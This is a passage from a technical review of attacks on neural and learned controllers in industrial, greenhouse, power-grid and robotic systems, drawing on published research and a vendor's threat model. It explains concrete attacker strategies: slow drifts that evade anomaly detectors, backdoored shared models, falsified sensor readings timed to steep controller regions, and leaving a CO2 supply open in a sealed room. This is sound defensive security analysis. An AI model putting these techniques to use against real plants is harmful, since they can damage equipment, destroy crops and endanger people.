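If the tank's controller reacts much more strongly, with a slope of −2.2 instead of −0.6, the loop becomes x(t+1) = −1.1x(t) even with an accurate thermometer. A tank that starts one degree too warm is then 1.1 degrees too cold, then 1.21 too warm, then 1.33 too cold, and after 25 steps it is more than 10 degrees off, because each correction overshoots by more than the previous deviation. In this tank, the strength of the response has to be between 0.1 and 2.1, because a weaker response can't stop the deviation from growing and a stronger one makes the swings grow.

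The local Lipschitz constant measures this steepness. It is the smallest number K such that, for any two readings in a given neighbourhood, the controller's commands differ by at most K times the difference between the readings. It is 0.6 for the first controller and 2.2 for the second. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (Kwak and Hwang, 2026) distinguishes the local constant from the global one, which has to hold for all readings. The proportional term of a PID controller is equally steep everywhere, at least until the valve is fully open, but a neural controller can have a slope of −0.6 around most readings and −2.2 around a few.

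Tests at typical operating points can easily miss such a region. Suppose an engineer tests the controller at readings one degree apart, and a steep band 0.1 degrees wide lies between two of them. The command changes by 0.54 in the gentle part and 0.22 in the steep part, so the engineer calculates an average slope of −0.76 and sees nothing wrong. The region is even easier to miss when the controller has more inputs. If it has six, and the steep region covers a tenth of the range of each, the region occupies only a millionth of all combinations. Plant records don't help much, because a well-run plant spends nearly all its time close to its targets.

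Training can miss these regions for a similar reason. Designers often add a penalty for steepness during training. Kobayashi and Yamanaka (2026), in *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing*, point out that averaging this penalty over all the data does too little about the worst points and puts effort into regions that are already smooth. Their version gives the worst points more weight. They also note that on real robots, slight sensor noise can trigger extreme actions and make the machine oscillate.

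A steep region sometimes causes a steady oscillation instead of a runaway. If the tank's controller is steep only within 10 degrees of the target and gentle beyond that, the swings stop growing at about 10.7 degrees, and the tank then alternates between too hot and too cold. Making the region a hundredth as wide shrinks the swings by the same factor. The product may then be fine, but the valve keeps moving, and Kwak and Hwang warn that such oscillation can greatly shorten the life of components.

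The obvious remedy is to limit the steepness everywhere, but a controller that reacts too weakly performs badly. *Neural-ESO* (2026) shows this trade-off in measurements of a learned controller with four different limits on its Lipschitz constant:

| Limit | Average tracking error, normal conditions | Average tracking error, unfamiliar conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.73 cm | 1.69 cm |
| 0.5 | 0.71 cm | 0.63 cm |
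| 1.0 | 0.37 cm | 1.53 cm |
| 2.0 | 1.43 cm | 2.59 cm |

The designers chose a limit of 1.0 because it was the most accurate in normal conditions. In unfamiliar conditions its error was about four times as large, while a limit of 0.5 still performed well. A designer who tested only in normal conditions would have had no reason to prefer 0.5.

Steepness alone also doesn't determine whether a loop is safe, because safety depends on the controller and the process together. A controller with a slope of +0.6 has the same Lipschitz constant as the one with −0.6, but it heats a tank that is already too hot, so the deviation grows by 70% per step. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured this combined effect in simulation. They made a tiny change to the starting state and calculated the average rate at which the changed run moved away from the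 original. In the tank, the gap between two such runs halves at each step with the gentle controller and grows by 10% with the steep one.

Young and Pugeault tested three learning methods. In simple tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, two of the methods produced control loops in which the gap between runs with slightly different starts shrank. In the harder tasks, which involved simulated walking and running, the gap grew under all three methods. With one walking controller, changing the initial angle of the torso by 0.0005 degrees led to a clearly different run after 50 steps and a noticeably different total score. The controllers had good average scores, so ordinary performance tests would not have shown this sensitivity. However, Young and Pugeault compared them only with a controller that did nothing, so it is unclear whether a conventional walking controller would have been less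 sensitive. Two runs can also diverge harmlessly if the walker puts its feet down at different moments.

### Why an attack can look like wear

The tank with a thermometer reading one degree high settles at 1.2 degrees below the target, so the thermometer shows 0.2 degrees below it and the controller adds a steady 0.12 units of heat per step. Now suppose that a second tank has an accurate thermometer but deteriorated insulation, and loses an extra 0.1 units of heat per step. Its thermometer also shows 0.2 degrees below the target, and its controller also adds 0.12 units. Once both tanks have settled, their logs are identical, although the first tank is six times as far from the target as the second.

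The logs would differ at the start, because a sudden error makes the reading jump. If the error grows slowly, the difference is hard to see. An engineer who sees these logs will probably suspect the insulation, since insulation failures are far more common than attacks on tanks.

Barbeau, Carle and colleagues (2019) explain in *Next Generation Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* that the right response to a fault is to repair the faulty part, but after an attack with forged readings the part may be sound, and repairing it does no good. New insulation would still leave the tank too cold. In IT, by contrast, ransomware displays a ransom demand, and even a quiet intruder often leaves traces such as an unfamiliar login or a changed file.

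Many industrial systems also keep poor records. According to NIST, they may lack error logging, and older equipment may not have the computing power to add it. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight other agencies, advises operators to log the inputs and outputs of every AI component. These logs would help an investigator reconstruct what the controller did. They would not distinguish the two tanks, because they would record the false reading as the input, but a second, independent thermometer would distinguish them.

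### Physical harm and the cost of stopping

Failures in these systems can cause physical harm that cannot be undone, such as a ruined batch of product or an injured passenger, whereas a deleted database can be restored from a backup. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots and vehicles controlled by AI, identifies irreversible harm as the main difference from purely digital AI. It adds that individually safe decisions can be unsafe in combination, so checking one command at a time is not enough. Depending on the process, the harm can take anywhere from a second or less on a road to days in a greenhouse.

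The contrast with IT isn't absolute. Ransomware in a hospital can delay treatment and lead to deaths, and Stuxnet broke machines whose controllers had no learned components. Mertoguno and colleagues think that an uncoordinated attack on one or two controllers is unlikely to cause major disruption in a large system. This is more reassuring for a power company with thousands of controllers than for a patient with one insulin pump.

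Switching off the affected system is often the first response to an IT attack, but it can make matters worse when the system controls a physical process. In the tank, the false reading keeps the temperature at a steady 1.2 degrees below the target, which may be tolerable. If an operator switches the controller off, the deviation grows by 10% per step and more than doubles within eight steps.

Unless a process has a safe stopped state, as a train does at a platform, operators need another way to run it before they can disconnect a controller they no longer trust. Barbeau and colleagues give the cooling of a nuclear reactor as an example of a function that nobody can simply stop. Similarly, a person with type 1 diabetes who disconnects a suspect pump still needs insulin from another source. According to NIST, even rebooting, which is routine in IT, is usually unacceptable in operational technology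 (OT) because it interrupts the process.

### Failure without an attacker

The same weaknesses can cause accidents. A trained network has learned how to respond only to conditions like those in its training data. Suppose the tank's neural controller learned from deviations of up to 3 degrees, and beyond that its cooling levels off at 1.8 units per step. That still slowly cools a tank that is 10 degrees too hot. At 20 degrees too hot, the reaction adds 2 degrees per step, the controller removes only 1.8, and the temperature keeps rising. A proportional controller with a slope of −0.6 would remove 12 units if the cooling equipment were powerful enough. The network could also have behaved differently beyond 3 degrees, because the training data did not determine its response there.

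In model drift, the process gradually changes while the model stays the same. CISA warns that a model can become less accurate when it receives data that its training did not cover or when the production process changes. Suppose the reaction in the tank becomes more vigorous over the years, so that an uncontrolled deviation grows by 50% per step instead of 10%. The old controller, with its slope of −0.6, still holds the tank on target when there are no disturbances. But a disturbance of one degree now takes 22 steps to shrink below 0.1 degrees instead of four, and a thermometer error of one degree shifts the tank by 6 degrees instead of 1.2. The loop has lost most of its safety margin, but the daily averages look the same as before.

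A PID controller with fixed settings would drift in the same way. Engineers have long experience of retuning its three numbers, but a network needs new data, training and tests, and the new data gives an attacker another chance to interfere. Drift isn't always severe. The ENEOS model at Yokkaichi coped with modifications to its plant.

When a controller fails for any of these reasons, a person usually has to take over. CISA warns that operators who rely heavily on AI can lose the manual skills they need when it fails, and may overlook safety problems that the AI has missed. Where AI acts directly on the process, a problem can also escalate before operators know about it. These warnings are advice, not measurements, but the reasoning is plausible. Operators at Yokkaichi had constant practice until the algorithm took over their valves, but someone who joined the plant afterwards may seldom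 have adjusted them by hand. CISA recommends that staff keep up their manual skills and learn to check an AI system's output against other evidence, such as separate temperature or vibration sensors and their own senses.

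## Where can an attacker reach the decision?

When a greenhouse gets too humid, its controller decides to dry the air. An attacker can interfere with that decision at the sensor, the wiring, the controller's stored settings or the operator's screen. *Evasion Attack and Defense on Machine Learning Models in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Wang, Ko and colleagues, 2023) sorts the entry points into the physical layer of sensors and actuators, the network, and the learned model, which an attacker usually reaches through the other two. A finer division is more useful because entry points differ in the access they require, and many also exist in a plant with plain PID control.

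IOGRUCloud, a climate control platform for greenhouses and indoor farms, is a full example. Andrii Vakhnovskyi, who founded the New York company behind it, reports in *IOGRUCloud* (2026) that more than 30 commercial sites in eight US states used the platform between 2017 and 2024. His later paper, *Threat Modeling and Attack Surface Analysis of IoT-Enabled Controlled Environment Agriculture Systems* (2026), lists the ways to attack it.

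### One decision and eight entry points

Suppose the air in one growing room is too damp. The platform controls the vapour pressure deficit, which measures how strongly the air draws water out of the leaves and depends on temperature and humidity. Many combinations of the two give the same deficit, so an optimiser picks the one that needs the least energy. PID controllers then work towards that temperature and humidity, while a small neural network keeps adjusting the strengths, or gains, of their three terms. The network has seven inputs, three hidden units and three outputs, with 36 parameters in all (7×3 + 3 + 3×3 + 3).

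| Entry point | Access an attacker needs | Does a conventional controller have it? |
|---|---|---|
| The air around the sensor | Presence near the sensor | Yes |
| The sensor and its settings | The sensor, its wiring or its supply chain | Yes |
| The network | A connection to the control network | Yes |
| Stored rules or weights | A login to the controller, or a way to change its files | Yes for targets and PID gains, no for weights |
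| Data for retraining | Influence over readings for days or weeks, or over stored records | Only during automatic tuning |
| The supplier or update channel | The supplier's systems, or another site that shares its model | Yes for software updates, no for shared models |
| The objective | The configuration, or the data behind the score | Yes for set points, no for learned trade-offs |
| The operator's display | A user account or the display software | Yes |

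The simplest way to reach the decision is through the air around the sensor. In the heated room, a lamp beside the thermometer would make the controller respond as if the whole room were warm, and password protection would not prevent this.

Greenhouse networks are little better protected. The platform's sensors and actuators communicate in ten ways, nine of which cannot check who sent a message or encrypt it. Some of these are plain electrical signals, in which a voltage or current represents a reading and nothing identifies the sender. An attacker on such a network can send a false humidity reading, or bypass the decision and order the dehumidifier to stop. Vakhnovskyi cites scans that found more than 18,700 devices using BACnet, one of these protocols, on the public internet, though the count covers all industries.

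Conventional equipment has similar problems. Refindustry's *Danfoss, Copeland and Trane address controller security vulnerabilities* describes a flaw that could let an attacker bypass a controller's administrator password. It also reports a scan that found 2,765 devices reachable from the internet, but does not show how many ran vulnerable software.

Tampering with stored settings is harder to detect when a controller keeps learning. An engineer can compare three fixed PID gains with the values on a commissioning sheet. If a network keeps learning, its weights change every day in normal operation, so a comparison with yesterday's copy shows differences whether or not anyone has tampered with the weights.

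The data used for retraining is the entry point most specific to learned systems, but conventional tuning has a similar weakness. The platform sets its initial PID gains with a standard procedure that drives the process back and forth for 15 to 30 minutes and calculates the gains from the response. False readings during that time could produce bad gains, even though no neural network is involved. A controller that learns continuously is exposed to the same kind of attack for years.

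An attacker who can change a controller's objective can make it pursue the wrong goal even when its sensor readings are accurate and it is working correctly. In a conventional system this means changing a set point. The greenhouse optimiser also weighs energy costs, which the platform takes partly from utility bills, so a wrong bill could change the temperature it chooses within the limits that operators have set.

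The display matters most when the system only gives advice. In Vakhnovskyi's example, the system recommends lowering the night temperature, with a stated confidence of 76% based on 23 similar growing cycles. A grower can ask for an explanation but can hardly redo the calculation. The system also learns from dismissed advice, so someone with a stolen operator account could influence later recommendations.

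### Sensor manipulation against conventional control

Experiments confirm that sensors are a serious entry point even when nothing in the controller has learned from data. In *CONFUSENSE*, Erba, Castellanos and colleagues studied drones with conventional flight software, which combines readings from several sensors to estimate the drone's position and motion, then uses ordinary control formulas to set the motors. By changing a sensor's settings, the researchers could crash a drone or divert it by more than 30 metres. They tested the effects of such changes on five hardware platforms and two control programs, and found that the existing countermeasures they examined were inadequate.

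The study assumes that the attacker can send messages on the wiring between the sensors and the flight controller, and has a copy of the same hardware to practise on. Many of these drones are sold to the public, so the second assumption is easy to meet. Wang and colleagues left white-box attacks out of their survey because they considered them less realistic, but an attacker who can take apart an identical machine may come close to the full knowledge those attacks require.

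Tu, Rampazzi and Hei (2023), in *Towards Adversarial Process Control on Inertial Sensor Systems*, interfered from outside with the motion sensors of a self-balancing scooter and with those controlling a motor whose speed depended on a measured direction. Earlier attacks of this kind used fixed or manually adjusted signals. Tu and colleagues used a program that observed the machine's response and adjusted the interference to match, which let them control the process for a period of time instead of disrupting it once. They describe the result as a proof of concept, and it applies to machines whose sensors can be influenced in this way.

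Replacing a neural controller with a PID controller would therefore not close this entry point, though it might change how much effect a given false reading has.

### The 123 threats

Vakhnovskyi used STRIDE, a method from Microsoft, to find the threats to his platform. The analyst checks whether someone could impersonate each part of a system, tamper with it, deny having used it, extract information from it, stop it working or gain extra privileges through it. Vakhnovskyi divided the platform into 25 elements: ten types of sensor, five types of actuator, the on-site controller, four communication channels, three cloud components and two links to outside services. He identified 123 threats across them.

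That number reflects how thoroughly he applied the method, not how many flaws he found. Six categories and 25 elements give 150 combinations to consider, and he derived the threats from the platform's design and published weaknesses, not by attacking a real greenhouse. He also scored each threat for severity, but 95 of the 123 fall in the top two of four bands, so the scores don't help an operator decide where to start. He acknowledges the scoring is subjective.

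Seven of the nine threats he describes individually have little to do with learning and would also exist in a greenhouse with plain PID control. They include a forged carbon dioxide reading and a stolen access key. The other two are switching the system to a more autonomous mode without the operator's approval and planting an altered model in the cloud, from which it could spread to many sites.

Vakhnovskyi calls this the first comprehensive threat model for such systems. An earlier study by Tripathi and colleagues listed 126 threats to smart greenhouses, but he says it did not cover the cloud or machine learning.

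Nobody independent appears to have checked the analysis. Vakhnovskyi is its only author, his company sells the platform, and he did not complete the expert review he had planned. He knows things about the platform that no outsider does, and publishing its weaknesses does not obviously help him sell it. But his papers contain mistakes that a reviewer might have caught. For example, he claims that air at 25.5°C and 52% humidity has the same vapour pressure deficit as air at 24°C and 55%. His own formula gives 1.56 kilopascals for the first and 1.34 for the second, and the humidity would have to rise to about 59% to keep the deficit constant.

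His references also have problems. He credits Fereidooni and colleagues with a study of threats to farms, presented at a 2022 conference. *Introducing the Cyber-Physical Data Flow Diagram to Improve Threat Modelling* (2026) cites a study with the same title, but names Khondoker as an author and places it at a different conference in 2021. The threats may still be real, but such errors are a reason for caution about figures that only the company can verify because the operating data are proprietary.

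### Five proposed attacks on learned control

Vakhnovskyi's most original contribution is a set of five attack classes that target or bypass the platform's learning parts. He reports no tests of them, either in a greenhouse or in simulation. He drew them from earlier research, such as work on poisoning regression models and deceiving anomaly detectors in water treatment, and argues that they should carry over to the platform.

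In what he calls stealth destabilisation, an attacker feeds slightly false readings to the network that tunes the PID gains. Over days or weeks, the network learns gains that barely keep the loop stable. The tank from the previous section shows why this is hard to notice. If false readings gradually raised its controller's response strength from 0.6 to 2.0, just below the limit of 2.1, the tank would still stay on target until something disturbed it. It would then recover as slowly as it did under model drift, while swinging between too hot and too cold.

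The threat model doesn't explain how the attack would get past the platform's safeguards against bad gains. The platform confines the gains to a range around their initial values, which is supposed to keep the loop stable. But Vakhnovskyi's stability argument concerns the error calculated from the sensors, so it may not hold when the sensors are wrong. The platform also compares neighbouring sensors and uses the middle reading, which protects against one false sensor out of three but not two. Without a test, we can't tell whether these safeguards would stop the attack.

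It is unclear which readings an attacker would have to falsify, because two papers list different inputs for the network. The platform paper lists the loop's own target, reading, recent errors and last command. *VPD-Centric Cascading Control with Neural Network Optimization for Energy-Efficient Climate Management* (Vakhnovskyi, 2026) lists air temperature, humidity, leaf temperature, carbon dioxide, light and two measures of the error in the vapour pressure deficit. If the second list is correct, a false light reading could change how strongly the heating responds.

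Another attack targets the anomaly detector, which learns normal conditions and raises an alarm when the readings depart from them. It has to retrain regularly because plants grow and seasons change. Suppose a simple detector accepts any temperature within one degree of the average over the past ten days. If an attacker raises the temperature by 0.1 degrees a day, the average rises too, and after 50 days the detector accepts a room that is five degrees too warm. A sudden rise of five degrees would have triggered the alarm.

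The platform also transfers what it learns at one site to others, and Vakhnovskyi warns that a compromised site could pass on a model with a backdoor. His concern is federated learning, in which sites keep their data private and send only changes to a shared model. A greenhouse federation might have five to 30 members, so each has much more influence than one phone in a federation of millions. In a plain average of ten sites, a single attacker contributes a tenth of the result.

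This attack applies less directly to the deployed platform than the threat model suggests. The platform paper describes federated learning as future work. *HierFedCEA* (Vakhnovskyi, 2026) confirms that the deployed system shares what it learns through a central cloud. The paper tests the federated version only in simulation. Vakhnovskyi writes that he knows of no published use of federated learning for greenhouse climate control, whereas the threat model describes plain averaging as the norm. The simulated version includes a check meant to give malicious participants less weight. He states that his experiments validated this check, but the results he presents include no attack. A compromised cloud could still spread a bad model to many sites, but the attacker would need different access.

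In the fourth proposal, "adversarial agronomic schedules", an attacker writes a schedule of watering, feeding or lighting in which every value is within its accepted range but the combination harms a particular crop at a particular stage. The attack does not alter the software's calculations, and the anomaly detector flags nothing. Vakhnovskyi overstates the case in calling this the first adversarial machine-learning attack on a living organism, because the same schedule would harm the plants if a simple timer carried it out. The practical point about harmful combinations is still sound, and it matches Ma and colleagues' warning about robots and vehicles.

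Finally, an attacker could distort the reward that the energy optimiser learns from, so that it settles on temperatures and humidities that save energy but slowly reduce crop quality. The energy figures would improve, while the harm would take weeks or months to show. The target is also uncertain here, because the threat model describes the optimiser as reinforcement learning, while the platform paper describes a neural network that learns how much energy each setting uses. The platform paper gives a reward formula but doesn't explain how the system learns from it.

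### How quickly the crop suffers

The threat model also estimates how long different kinds of interference take to cause damage:

| Interference | Time until damage |
|---|---|
| Watering stops, roots hang in mist | Minutes |
| Watering stops, roots lie in a thin film of water | 2–4 hours |
| Watering stops, plants grow in mineral wool | 6–24 hours |
| Watering stops, plants grow in coconut fibre | 12–48 hours |
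| Air becomes much too humid | 2–3 days for grey mould, 3–7 days for powdery mildew |
| Lamps interrupt the dark period that cannabis needs to flower | 2–3 nights |
| Ransomware locks the whole system | 3–7 days until total crop loss |

Vakhnovskyi gives no sources for the individual times, so they are best read as a grower's estimates. The most serious danger is to people, because growers add carbon dioxide to the air to make plants grow faster. In a sealed room, an attacker who kept the supply open could bring the odourless gas to a dangerous level within hours.

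Ordinary tampering, such as stopping a pump, causes the quickest harm and requires no knowledge of neural networks. Attacks on learning take days to months, and an operator who prepares only for sudden failures could mistake the damage for bad tuning or a poor harvest.

### What the vendor survey found

Vakhnovskyi also looked at ten vendors of greenhouse and indoor-farm technology. He found one published vulnerability among them, no bug bounty programme (paying outsiders to report flaws) and no certificate under IEC 62443, the international standards for industrial cybersecurity. His own company is not among the ten, but its platform replaced controllers from at least three of them. One of the ten sells crop monitoring and controls no actuators.

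The single vulnerability, in a product from the Dutch company Priva, could have let an attacker work out login details and connect remotely. The vulnerability may not concern greenhouses. CISA's advisory lists the affected sector as energy, and MITRE's *CVE-2022-3010*, the public record of the flaw, links to Priva's web pages for buildings. If the product controls only buildings, the count for greenhouse controllers is zero.

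A count of zero would not mean that the products are secure. SecurityWeek reports that products from Gardyn, which makes indoor home gardens and was not in the survey, had two critical and two high-severity vulnerabilities that could have allowed remote hacking. *3 Advisories and 2 Updates Published* (Coyle, 2026) dates CISA's advisory to 24 February 2026 and credits the discovery to an outside researcher, Michael Groberman. Gardyn has since released a fix. Home gardens differ from commercial greenhouses, but one researcher found more vulnerabilities in Gardyn's products than the public record shows for all ten surveyed vendors, so their short record may only mean that few people have looked.

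## How do false sensor readings mislead a neural controller?

Implausible sensor readings are easy to notice, so most researchers study an attacker who can change each of a controller's readings only slightly and chooses the changes that do the most harm.

### The formal problem

Suppose x(t) is the list of true readings at step t, such as temperatures and pressures. The attacker adds an error d(t), and the controller sees only the sum. If π is the controller's rule for turning readings into commands, its command is

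u(t) = π(x(t) + d(t))

where no reading is wrong by more than a limit e. The process responds from its true state, because a false temperature reading does not change the temperature itself:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t))

Each step earns a reward r(t), the score that the controller learned to maximise. The attacker picks d(t) at every step to make the total over the whole run as small as possible:

r(0) + γr(1) + γ²r(2) + …

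The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less. If the limit e is zero, there is no attack, and if it is very large, the attacker can show the controller any reading.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues introduced this formulation as the "state-adversarial Markov decision process" in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020). (A Markov decision process is the standard model in reinforcement learning, in which the next state depends only on the present state and the action.) Their version is slightly more general because the permitted false readings can differ between states.

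Zhang and colleagues showed how to calculate the worst possible attack on a fixed controller. The attacker can treat the process and the controller as a single system whose inputs are the false readings and whose reward is the controller's reward with the sign reversed. Finding the worst attack is then an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the true state at every step, which is realistic for someone who intercepts all the readings but not for someone who controls only one sensor.

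The defender's problem is harder. With true readings, there is always a controller that does at least as well as any other in every state. Under attack there may be no such controller, because doing better in one state can mean doing worse in another. Zhang and colleagues give an example with three states in which the attacker always reports a false state. The controller that is best with true readings then gets no reward, while one that acts at random still gets some.

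### How it differs from fooling an image classifier

Research on these attacks began with image classifiers, which can mislabel a picture after changes too small for a person to see. A controller usually outputs a number instead of a label, so its errors vary in size, and a small one, such as opening a valve to 41% instead of 40%, rarely does any harm. To cause harm, the attacker has to make the command wrong by enough or for long enough.

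An attacker can send many false readings, and their effects add up. Each wrong command leaves the process in a slightly worse state, and the next false reading adds to the damage from there.

The false readings must also stay physically plausible. Wang and colleagues point out that someone who falsifies the level in an acid tank needs to know the highest level the sensor monitors and stay below it. An operator might also notice if the reported level rises while the flow meters show more acid leaving than entering.

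The harm a false reading does also depends on its timing. An error that would cause a spill when a tank is nearly full can be harmless when the level is in the middle of its safe range. The best moment to attack may come only once a month.

### Simulated robots and aircraft

Zhang and colleagues tested white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the controller completely, on simulated walking robots. One attack searched for the permitted false reading that changed the controller's command most. Another first learned to estimate how good each command was in each situation, then searched for the reading that led to the worst command. The table shows average scores over 50 runs. The limits on false readings are in normalised units, which put all readings on a common scale.

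| Simulated robot | Limit on each error | No attack | Random errors | Strongest attack | Strongest attack on a smoothed controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-legged hopper | 0.075 | 3,168 | 2,915 | 734 | 1,403 |
| Two-legged walker | 0.05 | 4,620 | 4,480 | 914 | 2,468 |
| Humanoid | 0.075 | 5,271 | 5,648 | 884 | 6,074 |

Random errors lowered the hopper's score by 8% and the walker's by 3%, and did not lower the humanoid's. Deliberately chosen errors within the same limits lowered all three robots' scores by more than three quarters. The last column is for controllers that Zhang and colleagues trained to respond similarly to similar readings.

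Controllers that learned to play video games from screen images did even worse. When the attacker could change each pixel by at most 1/255 of its full range, the Pong score fell from 21, the best possible, to −21, the worst. These controllers also ran only in simulation, but the result is relevant to machines that steer by camera.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) then trained the attacker by reinforcement learning in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*. The attacker had to run the controller many times but needed no access to its internals. A strong earlier attack had made two simulated running robots fail and earn less than a tenth of their normal reward. The trained attacker made them run in the opposite direction. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also describes an attack that forces a controller to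 follow a policy the attacker chooses.

The 2021 work includes a controller with no neural network. It moved through a small grid towards a target, using a table that gave the best move for each square. It reached the target easily without interference, but repeatedly moved into a trap when the attacker could report a neighbouring square instead of the true one. Some of the weakness therefore comes from treating every reading as correct, and a more reliable network would not remove it.

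Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers*, studied a related attack on learned controllers for simulated machines, including an F-16 fighter and a humanoid robot. The attack shifted the machine's true state once, as a gust of wind or a bump in the ground might, and then let the controller continue without falsifying any readings. It was a black-box attack that searched by trial and error, using earlier results to choose each new trial.

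This experiment shows how rare the vulnerable moments can be. For the F-16, shifts were limited to the variation that the test model allows in its starting conditions, such as about 5% either way in airspeed and altitude. Random shifts led to a safety violation in 0.01% of runs, so random testing would have needed about 10,000 runs to find one failure. The search raised the rate to 2.60%. For the humanoid, the search raised the rate from 0.38% to 2.00%.

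The search didn't always help much. With one of the hopping robot's controllers, it raised the failure rate only from 1.71% to 1.97%. For the walking robots, Xiong and colleagues raised the limits on the shifts until random shifts caused failures in every controller. Those results can be used to compare the search with random shifts, but they can't show that the robots were fragile at a limit fixed in advance.

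### A power grid

Chung and Zhang (2026), in *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, attacked a neural network that controls voltage on a simulated local power grid with 123 connection points, or buses, and 20 solar installations. The network sets the inverters, batteries and other equipment once an hour. In this attack, also white-box, the attacker could change each voltage reading by up to 10% of the nominal voltage and used the network's own calculations to find readings that would push it towards its worst action.

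Chung and Zhang counted a violation whenever a bus's voltage was more than 5% from nominal. Over 50 simulated days, they counted 650 violations without an attack and 5,437 with one, or about 0.5 and 4.5 per hour.

A simpler attack, which calculated each false reading in one step, caused only 3,000 violations but lowered the reward from −7.1 to −23.3, while the more complex attack lowered it to −20.0. The reward also counts power losses and equipment use, so an attacker who minimises it, as in the formal problem, does not necessarily cause the most danger.

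The large increase in violations needs cautious interpretation. The limit on the false readings was twice the permitted voltage deviation, so a bus within the permitted range could appear to be far outside it. The network also performed poorly without an attack, allowing 650 violations. Chung and Zhang report no test with random errors of the same size, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from choosing the errors well.

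A network they trained against the stronger attack had no violations under either one. Both attacks choose each hour's readings separately, though, so an attacker who plans the whole day might do better. Zhang and colleagues had much less success in 2020, when adding attacks to the training cut the hopper's normal score from 3,168 to 174. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) also found that this kind of training gave inconsistent protection, but that penalising large changes in the response helped.

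### A nuclear heat exchanger

In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins*, Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026) attacked networks that predict conditions in a simulated heat exchanger of a kind relevant to advanced reactors. Such networks produce predictions almost immediately and can replace a detailed simulation, which here took 45 to 90 minutes. Each network predicts the pressure and flow at 3,977 points from 102 inputs: the speed and temperature of the fluid at the inlet, and the heat flow at 100 points along the wall.

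In this black-box attack, Roy and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm to find damaging inputs. They tested four network designs, all accurate to within about 1.5% on normal data, and counted an attack as successful if it changed the prediction by more than 30%. The table shows the success rates over 310 test cases.

| Network design | Effective number of sensitive inputs | One input changed | Three inputs changed | Ten inputs changed |
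|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMONet | 31.9 | 9.4% | 13.1% | 36.1% |
| NOMAD | 31.3 | 8.6% | 22.6% | 62.3% |
| S-DeepONet | 4.4 | 17.1% | 94.5% | 100% |
| POD-DeepONet | 1.0 | 24.5% | 25.2% | 29.6% |

Random changes to three inputs of S-DeepONet succeeded 1.0% of the time. With three or more inputs changed, an evolutionary search succeeded in 94–100% of cases, compared with 6–44% for a white-box method, which has full access to the network.

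The second column helps to explain the differences. If s₁ to s₁₀₂ measure how strongly each input affects the whole prediction, the effective number of sensitive inputs is

(s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₀₂)² / (s₁² + s₂² + … + s₁₀₂²)

This number equals 1 if only one input matters and 102 if they all matter equally. In S-DeepONet, about four inputs account for most of the effect, so an attacker can produce most of it by changing three of them. POD-DeepONet depends almost entirely on one input, but it builds each prediction from 32 fixed, smooth patterns, which limits how wrong the prediction can be.

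Roy and colleagues measured the error against each network's own prediction from the true inputs. Part of this error may be correct physics, because a real fall in inlet speed would change the flow, and even a perfect simulation would be wrong if given a false speed. But the four networks model the same equipment about equally well, so the gap between 13.1% and 94.5% must come largely from their design.

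The false values also weren't always close to the true ones. Each had to lie within one standard deviation of the average in the training data, so a true inlet speed of 5.0 metres per second could become 4.25. The attacks on S-DeepONet concentrated on the far end of the wall, where the true heat flow is close to zero, but the smallest value the attacker could insert was 6,285 watts per square metre. Comparing neighbouring points would probably have exposed the false value. Every successful attack on a single input passed a standard check for unusual predictions, but at most 28% of successful attacks passed when the attacker changed three or more inputs.

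This experiment had no control loop. A wrong prediction could hide a real problem or cause a bad adjustment, but only if an operator or a controller acted on it.

### Buildings, traffic lights and the attacker's knowledge

Published attacks on learned control of buildings and process plants are harder to find. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) notes that a thermostat needs only one sensor per zone, while more sensors make learned models more widely usable. A learned building controller may therefore depend on more readings that an attacker could falsify. The extra sensors can also help the defender, because software can cross-check their readings.

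*A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (2026) finds that earlier attacks on traffic lights mostly assumed a very capable attacker. Some needed full knowledge of the network or control of its reward, and others needed the complete traffic state or many coordinated vehicles. A more realistic attacker would see only one approach to the junction and could send only a limited amount of false data. Results for well-informed attackers therefore show how badly a controller can fail, but not how likely anyone is to be able to make it fail.

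### When feedback washes out the errors

Control engineers have good reasons to doubt that small false readings matter, because feedback keeps correcting the process, filters smooth the readings, and heavy equipment responds slowly. In the chemical tank described earlier, the simple controller halves any deviation at each step. An attacker limited to errors of one degree cannot push the temperature more than 1.2 degrees from its target, whatever sequence of errors they choose.

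Suppose a neural controller behaves the same way except for one flaw. When the thermometer reads between 0.9 and 1.1 degrees above the target, the controller adds 0.6 units of heat instead of removing about that much. Without an attacker, the tank still settles at its target because its temperature soon leaves this narrow range.

An attacker can make the thermometer show exactly one degree above the target for four steps in a row. The controller heats the tank each time, and the temperature climbs to 0.6, 1.3, 2.0 and 2.8 degrees above the target. The lowest reading the attacker can then show is 1.8 degrees, so the controller cools the tank to 2.0 degrees. The attacker can then show one degree again, and the cycle repeats. With the same limit on the errors, the tank gets up to 2.8 degrees too warm instead of 1.2. Random errors would hit the flawed range only occasionally.

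Feedback therefore washes out small errors if the loop shrinks deviations and no permitted false reading changes the command much. Zhang and colleagues proved a general result of this kind in 2020. Let D be the largest change that a permitted false reading can make to the controller's choice of action, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (completely different actions). An attack then lowers the total reward by at most αD, where

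α = 2(1 + γ/(1 − γ)²)R

and R is the largest reward or penalty for a single step. The guarantee is weak in practice. If γ is 0.99, a common choice, α is about 19,800R, but the total reward can only lie between −100R and 100R. The result therefore tells us nothing unless D is below about 0.01.

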